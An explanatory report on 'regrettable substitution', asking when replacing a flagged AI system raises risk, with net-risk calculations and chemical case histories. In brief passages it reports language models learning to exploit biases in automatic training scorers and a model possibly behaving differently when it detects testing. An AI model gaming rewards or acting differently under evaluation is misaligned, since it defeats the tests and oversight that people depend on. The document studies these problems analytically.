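# Regrettable substitution: when replacing a failed AI system raises risk

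## What regrettable substitution is, and how it applies to AI systems

Manufacturers used bisphenol A in hard plastics for decades. Many dropped it after evidence emerged that it interferes with hormones. Some of them switched to bisphenol S, a chemically similar substitute that turned out to disrupt hormones too.

A *regrettable substitution* happens when someone replaces a harmful thing with an alternative that later proves as harmful, or harmful in a new way. The idea comes from chemicals policy. On its face, it also fits an organisation that drops a chatbot after a scandal and adopts a competing one the same week.

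### The term and its origin

*Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks* (Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026), a study of European and international chemicals law, uses a definition close to the one above. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, a review of chemicals that last a long time and spread through water, uses a broader one. It also counts a substitute that nobody has tested broadly enough for hazards other than the original one. Under that definition, a substitution can be regrettable before anyone has shown that it causes harm. The phrase "harmful in a new way" is also loose, because almost every replacement brings some risk that the original lacked, even when it is a large improvement overall.

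The same review dates the concept's first appearance in the literature to 2011, but the phrase is at least slightly older. In November 2010 the American Cleaning Institute (2010), the trade association for US makers of cleaning products, wrote to California's toxic substances regulator to object to its draft rules on safer consumer products. The letter quotes the regulator's reason for one reporting duty: to "keep an eye out for any regrettable substitutions". It is unclear who coined the phrase. The institute objected that checks on a replacement delay it while people go on using a product already known to be harmful, a concern that is still relevant.

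*No Need for Regret* (Thomas and Marshall, 2026), written for a Massachusetts institute that helps companies cut their use of toxic chemicals, describes how companies usually end up with a bad substitute. A chemical works well at a reasonable price, but evidence accumulates that it harms health, so its users switch to one with a very similar structure. The new chemical works because it resembles the old one, and for the same reason it may well behave similarly in the body. Nobody has complete safety data on it, so companies use it until those data become available.

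*Scrutiny*, the amount of testing and monitoring a thing has had, therefore distorts the comparison. Dosunmu and colleagues point out that decades of regulatory attention produced extensive evidence on bisphenol A, while sales of bisphenols S and F grew substantially on far more limited evidence. European law contributes to this difference because it ties the data a company must supply to the tonnage it sells, so a substitute that sells only a few tonnes a year may have no chronic toxicity data. A *data gap* is a kind of harm for which nobody has tested the alternative, and it is easy to mistake for evidence of safety.

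Both mechanisms could plausibly operate in AI. Auditors and journalists examine a system that has failed in public, but they may not have examined a rival with just as many faults. Rival systems also learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so they may have a *shared failure*, a fault that switching does not remove. The analogy with chemicals is limited because a molecule's toxicity stays the same after purchase, whereas an AI supplier can change its product after the buyer has compared the options.

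### Models, applications and deployers

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI system. A language model takes in text and produces text. Most people use a model only through an *application*, such as a customer-service bot or a tool that drafts medical notes, which adds instructions, filters, data and a user interface to the model. In this report, "AI system" means the model together with everything the application adds.

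The distinction matters for switching because the model and the application can change separately. A company can move to a different supplier's application and get the same model, with the same faults. It can also keep an application for years while the supplier changes the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most regulatory and standards definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" to a few sources, chiefly Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, and finds the line between the two terms ambiguous.

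The *deployer* is the organisation that puts an AI system into use, such as a bank or a hospital, not the company that built the model. An *agent* is an application that lets a model take actions, such as running code or sending email, as well as answer questions. When a deployer replaces the model inside an agent, the new model gets the accounts and permissions that the deployer chose for the old one.

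Most leading models are hosted, meaning they run on their makers' computers and customers reach them over the internet. The maker of an *open-weight model* instead publishes its numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, which the maker can neither monitor nor switch off. *Model retirement* happens when a maker stops offering a hosted model, usually because it has a newer one. Every application that depends on the old model must then switch to another, whether or not anything was wrong with the old one.

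In this report, the *flagged system* is the AI system in use that a failure, ban, dispute or critical test has singled out. An *alternative* is anything that could take over its job.

As of December 2026, no study appears to apply the term "regrettable substitution" to the choice between AI systems. The closest is *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which concerns the training of a single model. Developers train language models partly against an automatic scorer that estimates how good each answer is. Scorers have biases, such as giving higher marks to longer answers, and models learn to exploit them during training. The paper shows that correcting one such bias can push the model into exploiting another, and that the usual measures of improvement cannot distinguish this from a real reduction. Testing for several biases at once helps, but it can only certify "no substitution within the measured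 panel", a problem toxicologists would recognise. This evidence is about repairing a model and does not show whether users who change systems come to more or less harm.

### Why people drop an AI system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest collection of cases. It covers 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, from predictive policing to exam grading, and reconstructs a timeline for each from news reports, court documents and other public material. In 24 of the 40, an organisation had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place, for varied reasons. The cases mostly predate current generative AI, and the researchers warn that the pattern they found may not fit it.

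Malfunction is the simplest reason to withdraw an AI system. The US National Eating Disorders Association abandoned its wellness chatbot, Tessa, after users publicised its harmful advice. The association had fired its hotline staff shortly before the complaints spread, so some people looking for an alternative to Tessa may have wanted to talk to those staff.

In cases of misuse, people may do damage with a system that works exactly as its makers intended. Johnson and colleagues observe that a more accurate surveillance tool can still violate civil rights. Fear of misuse can be enough to get a system withdrawn. According to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Anthropic temporarily disabled its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, after the Trump administration ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Neither model had malfunctioned, but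 the administration was reportedly worried that attackers would bypass their safety restrictions and use the models for cyberattacks.

That case was also a government order, and legal bans can have different grounds. A Dutch court stopped the government from using a fraud-detection algorithm because it violated the right to privacy. The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years because of the risks to consumers. A ban may follow from a system's failure or from a judgment that nobody should use any system for that purpose.

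Contract disputes and retirements have even less to do with failure. A deployer and a supplier can end their contract because they disagree about price or permitted uses, even when both consider the system sound. Makers usually retire systems according to their product schedules.

Only some of these switches follow a failure. The others are still useful evidence of how quickly people move, where they go and what problems they run into. They cannot show that a failure caused anyone to leave, or that people who leave because of a failure choose replacements as others do. Someone who has just had dangerous advice from a chatbot may look for something quite different from someone whose usual model is no longer available. Bans and retirements are useful to researchers because they force out satisfied and dissatisfied users alike, so the people who switch are a less self-selected group.

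It is hard to sort real cases by the reason for abandonment. Owners chose to abandon most of the algorithms in the collection, and relatively few of them publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial projections influenced some decisions, so a withdrawal that looks like a response to harm may have been mostly about money.

### Who switches, and to what

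A single user can change chatbots in a few minutes, and usually nobody records it. A deployer switches on behalf of its staff or customers, who may never learn of the change. A government can remove a system for everyone in its territory at once, but that does not decide what they use instead. Some people cannot switch at all. For example, a disabled person whose hours of home care depend on a state's algorithm has no alternative. This is partly why Johnson and colleagues studied decisions by organisations rather than by individual users.

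A flagged system can also stay in use elsewhere after one deployer drops it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction product, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica. The company had contracts with dozens of other US cities, and many of those contracts had not been disclosed before. Counting only Los Angeles would overstate how much harm the decision removed.

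One alternative to a failed system is a repaired version of it. When independent investigators found flaws in a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, its maker, Epic, released a second version with completely different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting. A hospital that adopted this nominal repair was taking on something close to a new and untried system.

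Another possible replacement is a rival model. Companies caught unprepared by the June 2026 shutdown could consider other models, and a security executive interviewed by IT Brew suggested a mix of leading, older and open-weight ones. A second interviewee advised building systems so that one model can be swapped for another. This is sensible protection against losing a supplier. It also makes it easier to install a *drop-in replacement*, an alternative that takes the old one's place while the rest of the product or workflow stays the same.

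*Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* distinguishes between replacing one chemical with another, redesigning the product, and changing the wider system so that nobody needs the chemical's function. Companies have often preferred replacing the chemical because redesign tends to be more complex and may cost more up front, and regrettable substitutions have followed. Weis (2016) adds in *The Value of Alternatives Assessment* that a buyer who starts from the function can consider options that are not chemicals.

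For AI, the corresponding options are a human or no system at all. After a court struck down the algorithm that Arkansas used to allocate home-care hours, officials hurried to set up a new process and train human assessors. British exam boards replaced grades assigned by an algorithm with grades based on teachers' assessments. Twitter simply stopped using an algorithm to crop users' pictures. Neither option is safe by default, because humans also make errors and having no system can leave a job undone.

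### The question to answer

Johnson and colleagues followed their cases past the point of abandonment, checking whether owners reopened old decisions, paid compensation or sold the product on under another name. They did not measure whether the people affected were better off under whatever came next. Judging whether a substitution is regrettable requires knowing whether expected harm falls once the alternative, the people who move and the transition are all counted. Expected harm weights each possible harm by its probability. *Net risk* compares expected harm after the switch, from all sources including the switch itself, with expected harm without it.

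This test is more lenient towards an alternative than the chemical definitions are. An alternative with a new but smaller fault can pass, and one that lacks test data neither passes nor fails until somebody makes at least a rough numerical estimate of what the tests might find. The test also applies before the outcome is known, whereas people judge a substitution regrettable in hindsight, so a deployer can make a sensible choice that turns out badly.

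Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether replacing a system was an improvement. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) imagines a new algorithm replacing COMPAS, a widely used program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The choice between the two programs depends on the cases where they would disagree about parole. But once the new program has completely replaced COMPAS, people can see its mistakes but not the ones COMPAS would have made. The paper warns that they could therefore reject the new program even if it is better.

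The people who move need to be considered separately because they do not all go to the same place. If a charity closes its chatbot, some users may call a helpline, some may ask a general-purpose chatbot not designed for them, and some may stop looking for help. An average safety score for the most popular alternative would leave out most of these outcomes.

The changeover itself can also cause harm. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), a proposed method for vetting AI projects, has teams check whether their system will replace a human, technical or hybrid one that serves a safety-critical function, and whether the replacement could cause unacceptable outage or harm. The same check makes sense when the system being replaced is an AI. An alternative that is safer in steady use can still do damage in its first month, while staff are learning to use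 it and nobody yet knows where it fails.

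## How to calculate whether a switch lowers risk

A deployer can estimate the harm from an AI system by multiplying three numbers: how often the system fails per task, how many tasks it handles, and how much damage an average failure does. Switching adds a fourth number, the harm from the changeover. If A is the flagged system and B is the alternative:

- expected harm without a switch = A's failure rate × A's exposure × A's severity
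- expected harm with a switch = B's failure rate × B's exposure × B's severity + transition harm

The switch lowers net risk if the second total is smaller than the first.

### What goes into each term

The *failure rate* depends on what the deployer counts as a failure, so the rates for A and B are comparable only if they use the same definition. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies a model's failure probability by the expected number of queries, as above, under three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a broader one adds cases where the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest also adds gibberish. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in expected failures when in wide use.

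*Exposure* is the number of tasks, and it can change with the switch. If the new system fails half as often but staff like it and give it twice as many tasks, the number of failures stays the same. The calculation needs a separate line for users who switch to something other than the official replacement, with the failure rate of whatever they use instead.

*Severity* measures different failures on one scale, such as money lost or injuries. It is often the least certain of the four numbers. When two systems do the same job, the deployer needs only the ratio between their severities, which is easier to guess than either severity alone.

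*Transition harm*, such as outages and early mistakes by staff, happens once, so it matters most when the deployer will use the replacement only briefly.

### Why a little-watched system looks clean

Nobody observes a failure rate directly. A deployer sees recorded failures, which are the product of three things:

recorded failures = true failure rate × exposure × chance of detection

Suppose two systems each fail seriously 5 times per 100,000 tasks. One handles 1,000,000 tasks for a deployer who detects 80% of its failures, so about 40 are recorded. The other handles 50,000 tasks for a deployer who detects 20%, so it averages 0.5 recorded failures and has a 61% chance of having none. The second system's record will look much better, even though the two systems are equally dangerous.

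Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a trial reports none, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling such studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. Voluntary reports are even weaker evidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises drug companies against using them to estimate how common a side effect is. Press stories about AI failures are the same kind of data, so counting them is a poor way to rank two systems.

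### A worked example

In this invented example, flagged system A had 50 serious failures in 1,000,000 tasks, or 5 per 100,000. Alternative B had none in 20,000 tasks. We assume for now that both systems do the same job, that their failures are equally severe, and that someone detected every failure.

B's record is weak evidence that it is safer than A. A system with A's failure rate would average one failure in 20,000 tasks, and 37% of the time it would have none.

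The *rule of three*, from medical statistics, gives a quick upper limit on a failure rate. If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. A system with failure rate *r* has a probability of about e^(−*rn*) of completing *n* tasks without a failure, and this probability drops to about 5% when *rn* reaches 3. For B the bound is 3/20,000, or 15 per 100,000, so its clean record is compatible with a failure rate three times A's.

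The bound is an upper limit on B's rate, and treating it as an estimate can overstate B's risk, just as it can make a drug's unseen side effects look more common than they are. A deployer who rejected every alternative with a bound above A's known rate would almost always keep A, simply because A has handled fifty times as many tasks.

To get an actual estimate, the deployer needs a *prior*, a statement of which failure rates seemed plausible before B's test. A gamma distribution is convenient for this. It has a mean and a *shape*, a number that controls how the plausible rates spread around the mean. A gamma prior with shape 1 and mean 6 per 100,000 carries as much weight as having already seen one failure in 16,667 tasks. Updating it means adding the new failures and the new tasks:

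- A: (1 + 50) / (16,667 + 1,000,000) = about 5.0 per 100,000
- B: (1 + 0) / (16,667 + 20,000) = about 2.7 per 100,000

The chance that B's true rate is above 5.0 per 100,000, which would make the switch a regrettable substitution, is e^(−0.00005 × 36,667), or 16%. On these assumptions, the deployer should expect about 50 serious failures from A over the next million tasks and about 27 from B, so switching probably lowers risk.

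Now suppose A's maker offers a repair that halves A's rate to 2.5. B's expected rate, 2.7, is then slightly higher, although there is only a 40% chance that B is worse. Both can be true because B's rate cannot fall below zero but could be far above 2.5, which raises its average. The repair removes the case for adopting B even though B's record is unchanged, and a deployer who compares B only with the unrepaired A will miss this.

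Estimates of how much a repair lowers risk need evidence too. Epic's second sepsis model used a different definition of what it was predicting, and a repair that drastic should have its own prior rather than be assumed to halve the risk.

### How much testing would settle it

By the rule of three, it takes 60,000 tasks without a failure to bound B's rate below 5 per 100,000, and 120,000 to bound it below 2.5. If B's true rate were 1 per 100,000, a fifth of A's, it would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 60,000 tasks. A deployer who insists on a perfect record would then reject a much safer system. It is better to allow for an occasional failure and test for longer. With one failure, it takes about 95,000 tasks to bound the rate below 5 per 100,000.

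Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test should shift someone's beliefs by comparing how likely the result is for a safer system and for a more dangerous one. For B, a run of 20,000 clean tasks is only about 1.6 times as likely at a failure rate of 2.5 per 100,000 as at 5 per 100,000. A run would need around 92,000 clean tasks to be ten times as likely. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to reach that tenfold ratio for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but far too small for failure rates like A's and B's.

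Testers can get more evidence from each trial by choosing harder trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the harm being tested for occurs once in a thousand prompts, one failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause no harm. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe systems provides no evidence.

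These calculations all assume that the trials are roughly independent and resemble the deployer's real work. The stress-testing paper's 9,000 answers per model came from 90 prompts, each run 100 times, which is much less varied than 9,000 different tasks. But testing each prompt only once or a few times underestimates the risk in use, according to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which found failures in about 5.5% of answers even with the models' randomness setting at zero. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and more testing of the same kind would not fix that.

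### Changing the assumptions

The table changes the example one assumption at a time. Rates are per 100,000 tasks, and "worse" means worse than the rate shown for A.

| Change | A's rate | B's expected rate | Chance that B is worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.0 | 2.7 | 16% |
| A's maker halves its failure rate | 2.5 | 2.7 | 40% |
| Testers catch only half of B's failures | 5.0 | 3.8 | 26% |
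| B shares the fault behind 30 of A's 50 failures | 5.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Prior mean of 20, shape 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 29% |
| Prior mean of 20, shape 2 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 56% |

If testers catch half of B's failures, 20,000 clean tasks are worth only 10,000, and the rule-of-three bound doubles to 30 per 100,000.

The shared failure weakens the case for switching more. It accounts for 3 of A's 5 failures per 100,000 tasks, so B starts with those 3 plus any from its own faults. Switching can remove only the other 2, and B's own faults will probably replace most of those. Reducing the prior for B's own faults in proportion gives a mean of 2.4, which the clean test lowers to 1.6. B's test could easily have missed the shared failure, because a fault this rare has a 55% chance of not appearing in 20,000 tasks. Researchers can measure how often rival models fail on the same inputs, and this number deserves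 more attention than buyers probably give it.

The prior matters a lot because B's test is small. Under a prior with shape 1, rates near zero are the most plausible, so after 20,000 clean tasks B's expected rate is below 5.0 however high the prior mean was. Under a prior with shape 2, rates near zero are unlikely, and a mean of 20 then reverses the recommendation. Both priors are reasonable for a new product with no track record, so a deployer who gets opposite answers from them does not yet have enough data on B.

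None of these rows includes failures caused by the changeover itself. Suppose there are 30 serious ones. In the original example, B prevents about 23 failures per million tasks, so it must handle about 1.3 million tasks to offset those 30. With the shared fault, B prevents only about 4 per million and needs more than 7 million tasks. If B's maker retires it before then, the switch will have caused more failures than it prevented, even though B was the safer system throughout.

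Switching is right when the expected reduction in harm per task, multiplied by the number of tasks the deployer will really give B, exceeds the harm caused by the transition. The reduction has to be measured against the best alternative to B, which may be a repaired A, a human or no system. The comparison also has to account for severity. If B's failures do twice as much damage as A's, B's 2.7 is equivalent to 5.4, and A is safer. A deployer who can spot B's failures quickly and return to A can accept a fairly high chance that B is worse, because the mistake would be short. That chance is much harder to accept if A will no longer be available.

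### The optimizer's curse

The example has one alternative, but a deployer leaving a flagged system usually has several, which introduces another bias. If five alternatives all fail as often as A and the deployer tries each on 20,000 tasks, there is a 90% chance that at least one will have no failures. The deployer will naturally pick that one, but its failure rate in use will still be 5 per 100,000, the same as A's.

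James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Every estimate contains some error, and the option with the highest estimate is likely to have been overestimated, so it tends to disappoint. In their simplest illustration, quoted in the online introduction *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and someone estimates each with an unbiased error that has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse*, which fixed a simulation mistake, the disappointment still shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. The curse is therefore worst for a buyer choosing between similar products with little evidence.

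It also makes the comparison with the flagged system unfair, because chance has little effect on A's rate over a million tasks, while the winning rival was selected partly by luck.

Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected of a typical option, and moving it further when there is less evidence. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author used the same kind of method, hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's. The gamma prior in the worked example already makes this adjustment, raising B's apparent rate from zero to 2.7. If the prior describes the candidates well, the estimate for the best-looking one needs no further correction. A deployer without a reliable prior can retest the chosen system on new tasks and ignore the score used to choose it.

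### Who bears the new risk

Adding up expected harm can hide a change in the kind of harm or in who suffers it. In their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*, John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguished the *target risk*, which a decision is meant to reduce, from *countervailing risks*, which the decision creates. They sorted the trade-offs into four kinds, according to whether the new risk is of the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

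A *risk offset* occurs when a replacement system poses the same risk to the same people. For example, a hospital replaces a note-writing tool that invents symptoms, and the new tool also invents symptoms for the same patients.

In a *risk substitution*, the same people face a different risk. For example, the new tool might invent nothing but leave out patients' allergies. Lofstedt and Schlag (2016), in *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, describe a medical case. After the "mad cow disease" scandal, English regulators replaced reusable instruments for removing tonsils with single-use ones. They feared that reuse could spread the human form of the disease, though this was only a statistical possibility. After the switch, several hundred patients had excess bleeding and one died. The regulators reversed the decision in less than a year.

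A *risk transfer* moves the same risk to other people. A bank might replace a fraud detector that wrongly freezes pensioners' accounts with one that wrongly freezes recent immigrants' accounts. Passenger-side airbags had a similar effect. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites US government figures showing that they had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The total was clearly favourable, but it did little to address parents' concerns about the risk to their children.

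A *risk transformation* changes both the kind of risk and who bears it. For example, a company could replace a chatbot that gives customers bad advice with human staff, who would have to deal with abusive messages all day.

Under the net-risk formula, a switch that moves risk from one group to another counts as neutral if the total stays the same. A deployer that considers this unacceptable can calculate the total for each group separately. It should do this before the switch, because the people who would bear the new risk are often not the ones who complained about the old one.

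### Does this kind of analysis favour doing nothing?

In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) argue that risk tradeoff analysts look for an intervention's side harms and ignore its side benefits, which consistently biases their results against acting. They argue that the method developed as a tool of deregulation in the United States and kept this bias even after people with other politics adopted it. In one of their examples of missed benefits, tighter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide.

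The objection also applies to AI. Someone who wants to keep a flagged system can always think of one more thing that might go wrong with its replacement. The benefits of switching get less attention. Migration may uncover old errors in the workflow, and a deployer that has learned to work with a second supplier will cope better with the next outage.

Graham and Wiener had a reason to expect fewer side benefits than side harms. Organised groups press officials to remove risks that affect them, and officials pay little attention if a risk moves to people who have no voice in the process. No comparable pressure produces accidental benefits. Rascoff and Revesz reply that this explains at most the two kinds of trade-off in which the risk moves to other people. They also point out that lobbyists have good reason to prefer proposals with side benefits, because the beneficiaries become allies.

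Evidence from US air-quality rules supports Rascoff and Revesz's view that side benefits are important. Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, found that these benefits were pivotal to the net-benefit calculation in nearly half of the cases they studied. Side harms may also be less common than those who warn of them suggest. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed many alleged cases and judged only a few to be genuine. Safer alternatives had often been available. Graham and Wiener disputed the selection of cases and several verdicts, including one on whether banning asbestos brake linings had made roads more dangerous.

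Defenders of the method mostly accept that it should count side benefits as well as side harms. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, says that a full analysis covers both and that the 1995 book said so too. Lofstedt and Schlag concede that most studies had concentrated on the harms, but they consider this partly justified because regulators tend to emphasise the benefits of their own proposals, which leaves outsiders to look for the risks. That defence seems weak for a deployer, which makes the decision itself and has nobody on the other side to balance its errors.

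Two further replies are more useful in practice. An analyst can stop looking for side effects when the likely improvement in the decision doesn't justify the expense of searching and the harm that delay allows. This answers the American Cleaning Institute's worry about checks that keep a known hazard in use. Wiener also recommends looking for what he and Graham call *risk-superior moves*, which reduce several risks at once. For airbags, these were putting children in the back seat and designing airbags that adjust to the passenger. A deployer choosing between A and B might find it safer to keep A for routine tasks and give the dangerous ones to a human than to use either system for everything.

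I.e. the bias is in how people fill in the formula, and the fix is to enter side benefits as negative harm.

### Leaving as a way to improve the maker

Customers who leave an unsafe system cost its maker money, which gives the maker a reason to improve safety for everyone who stays. This side benefit could be larger than everything else in the calculation.

Suppose the deployer in the example has 1,000,000 tasks a year and A handles another 100 million for other customers. At 5 failures per 100,000, those customers suffer 5,000 serious failures a year. If the deployer's departure leads A's maker to reduce A's failure rate by 1%, this prevents 50 failures a year, about twice as many as the deployer avoids by moving to B. Switching could then be right for society even if B were no safer for the deployer. But 1% is a guess, and a generous one for a customer that accounts for about 1% of A's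 use. Many customers leaving together would be more likely to prompt the maker to improve A.

The incentive works only if the maker knows why its customers left. A deployer that leaves over a safety failure without saying why looks the same in the maker's accounts as one that left for a lower price. The maker also doesn't get this information when a ban or a model retirement forces customers to move. Leaving can also harm the customers who remain, because those who left may have reported the most faults.

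A more serious problem is that customers respond to recorded failures, which a maker can reduce either by making its system safer or by making failures harder to detect. If customers leave a closely watched system for one that nobody has examined, they reward the second maker for avoiding scrutiny, and other makers will notice. Switching improves safety when customers first account for how much each system is used and how likely its failures are to be detected. Otherwise, it may mostly encourage makers to hide failures.

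A deployer can often get much of the benefit of switching by credibly threatening to leave if the failure rate is still above a specified level at a set deadline. The threat gives the maker the same incentive as a switch would, while a repair is still possible. It is credible only if the deployer has an alternative it would be willing to use.

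## Case histories: what replaced hazardous chemicals

The calculations above used invented failure rates. Chemicals policy has real examples of replacement, some with decades of follow-up. In each of the four cases below, companies replaced a hazardous chemical with one that later caused concern too. The evidence against the replacements ranges from injuries in workers to studies of zebrafish behaviour.

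### Bisphenol A to bisphenols S and F

Companies switched from bisphenol A to bisphenols S and F, although there was much less evidence about the substitutes. Canada, the United States and European countries banned bisphenol A in baby products, mostly between 2010 and 2012. People's exposure to the substitutes has increased since then, according to *Development and child health in a world of synthetic chemicals*.

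Serious doubts about bisphenol S appeared in less than a decade. *Rethinking Directed Technical Change* (Biggi, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 article for the finding that bisphenol S is as oestrogenic as bisphenol A and as toxic to embryos. *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* reports that by 2024 the European Chemicals Agency was recommending restrictions on more than 30 bisphenols.

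There is good evidence that the substitutes act on the same hormones as bisphenol A, but weaker evidence on how many people they have harmed and whether they do more damage than it does at the doses people receive.

### Methylene chloride and trichloroethylene to 1-bromopropane

Methylene chloride and trichloroethylene are industrial solvents known or suspected to cause cancer. In the late 1990s companies increasingly replaced them with 1-bromopropane, which did not yet have an official cancer warning. Within months of the change, case reports described severe nerve damage in workers, according to *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* (Jacobs, Malloy and colleagues, 2015). About fifteen years later the US National Toxicology Program classified 1-bromopropane as "anticipated to be a human carcinogen", so the switch may not have removed even the cancer risk.

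This is the most direct evidence of the four, because the replacement injured identifiable people. Case reports don't include the number of other workers who used the solvent without injury, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. The nerve damage was probably noticed quickly because it was severe and affected small groups of people who handled the solvent at work, neither of which was true of the cancer risk.

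### Brominated flame retardants to organophosphates

Manufacturers used polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs) to make furniture, electronics and children's products harder to ignite. By the early 2000s, European companies were voluntarily giving up the PBDE most common in furniture foam. Rodent studies suggested that it could harm children's developing brains, and researchers had found that it was widespread in breast milk (*Addressing systemic problems with exposure assessments to protect the public's health*).

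After alarm about the effects of PBDEs on developing brains, US manufacturers agreed with their government to stop making them and switched to other flame retardants, many of them organophosphates. *Project TENDR*, a consensus statement on chemicals and brain development, says that many of the replacements were similar in structure to known nerve poisons and that nobody had adequately assessed their effects on developing brains.

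More than a decade after the European phase-out, Weis wrote that many of the substitutes "may be as concerning" as the originals, citing a study of zebrafish. *Multiple-Criteria Decision Analysis for Assessments of Chemical Alternatives (MCDA-ACA)* later screened 16 possible replacements for another PBDE, decaBDE, and classified all 16 as regrettable. Its screen is strict, because a chemical fails if it does badly enough on one type of hazard, however well it does on the rest. Some of the data were also computer predictions. None of the 16 met a standard modelled on European law, but that does not mean each is as dangerous as decaBDE. Of the four cases, this one has the least evidence that the replacement caused harm.

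### PFOA to GenX

PFOA is one of the PFAS, a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers used it to make non-stick plastics. In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and eight companies agreed on a voluntary phase-out. The targets were to cut emissions and product content by 95% by 2010 and to work towards eliminating them by 2015, according to EPA's *Basic Information*. In 2008 DuPont notified the agency of a replacement it called GenX.

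EPA's 2009 *Consent Order and Determinations Supporting Consent Order* records in unusual detail what a regulator knew when a substitute, GenX, came into use. DuPont had submitted many short tests, but its longest feeding study dosed animals for only 28 days. Rats cleared GenX from their blood in 4 to 28 hours, and the agency concluded that it had a "different and less toxic profile" than PFOA. EPA also expected GenX to be highly persistent and thought it might become a major substitute for PFOA, but had no data on cancer or other chronic effects.

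Even the short tests were open to interpretation. In the 28-day rat study, the investigators put the highest harmless dose for males at 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA's reviewer looked at the same blood and liver changes and put it at 0.3, a hundred times lower.

The agency let production go ahead on the condition that DuPont capture or destroy 99% of its emissions and carry out further studies, including a two-year cancer study. Most of these studies were due only once production reached certain volumes.

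In 2015 researchers found GenX in the river downstream of the plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina. A year later they measured up to 4,500 nanograms per litre at a drinking-water intake 90 miles away, according to *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, a review of US regulation. The highest reading was 450 times the EPA's later drinking-water limit, which *Residential Garden Produce Harvested Near a Fluorochemical Manufacturer in North Carolina* gives as 10 nanograms per litre. The contamination affected more than 200,000 residents. Pritchett, Rinsky and colleagues (2019) report in *Targeted Biomonitoring for GenX and Other Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* that local health departments were asking the state for guidance by June 2017. The EPA's Office of Inspector General found in *EPA Toxic Substances Control Act Consent Orders Need Better Coordination* (2020) that the office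 that wrote the consent order and the office that enforced it had not communicated enough.

Meanwhile, DuPont was sending the EPA further studies. The Intercept (2022) reported that these showed GenX had toxic effects matching PFOA's, and in some cases worse ones. About twelve years after the order, the EPA used the studies to set a safety threshold for GenX considerably lower than its threshold for PFOA at the time.

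It is still unclear whether GenX is worse than PFOA. The comparison used a PFOA threshold from 2016 that the EPA was already reviewing. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution*, say that the alternatives to PFOA and its relative PFOS are generally less toxic and build up less in the body. However, many persist and spread in the environment just as the originals do, and products often need larger amounts of them to be as effective.

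Evidence on people is limited. Researchers tested the blood of 344 residents of Wilmington, a city supplied by the contaminated river, in 2017 and 2018 and detected no GenX, according to *Changing the structure of PFOA and PFOS*. This is somewhat reassuring, but if people clear GenX as quickly as rats do, a blood test would miss exposure that had ended weeks earlier. GenX was a regrettable substitution under the broad definition, which counts inadequate testing. Whether it was one under the net-risk test depends on doses and quantities that nobody has fully measured.

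*Regrettable for whom?* (Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues, 2025) objects to the word "regrettable" because it suggests an accident. Drawing on interviews with people involved, lawsuits, regulatory documents and industry papers, it argues that the outcome was a foreseeable result of corporate influence and weak law. The 2009 order partly supports this argument, since the EPA recorded its main concerns before large-scale production began. But the agency also had data suggesting that GenX was an improvement, so it could foresee a serious risk without being certain that the substitute would fail.

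### Recurring causes

The most familiar cause of regrettable substitution is a drop-in replacement from the same chemical family. Such a chemical does a similar job and requires little change to manufacturing processes or product testing, as *Grouping strategies* points out. Biggi and colleagues add that chemists prefer to develop variants of what they know, and that a close relative of a banned chemical can satisfy the letter of the law. Bisphenol S and GenX fit this pattern well.

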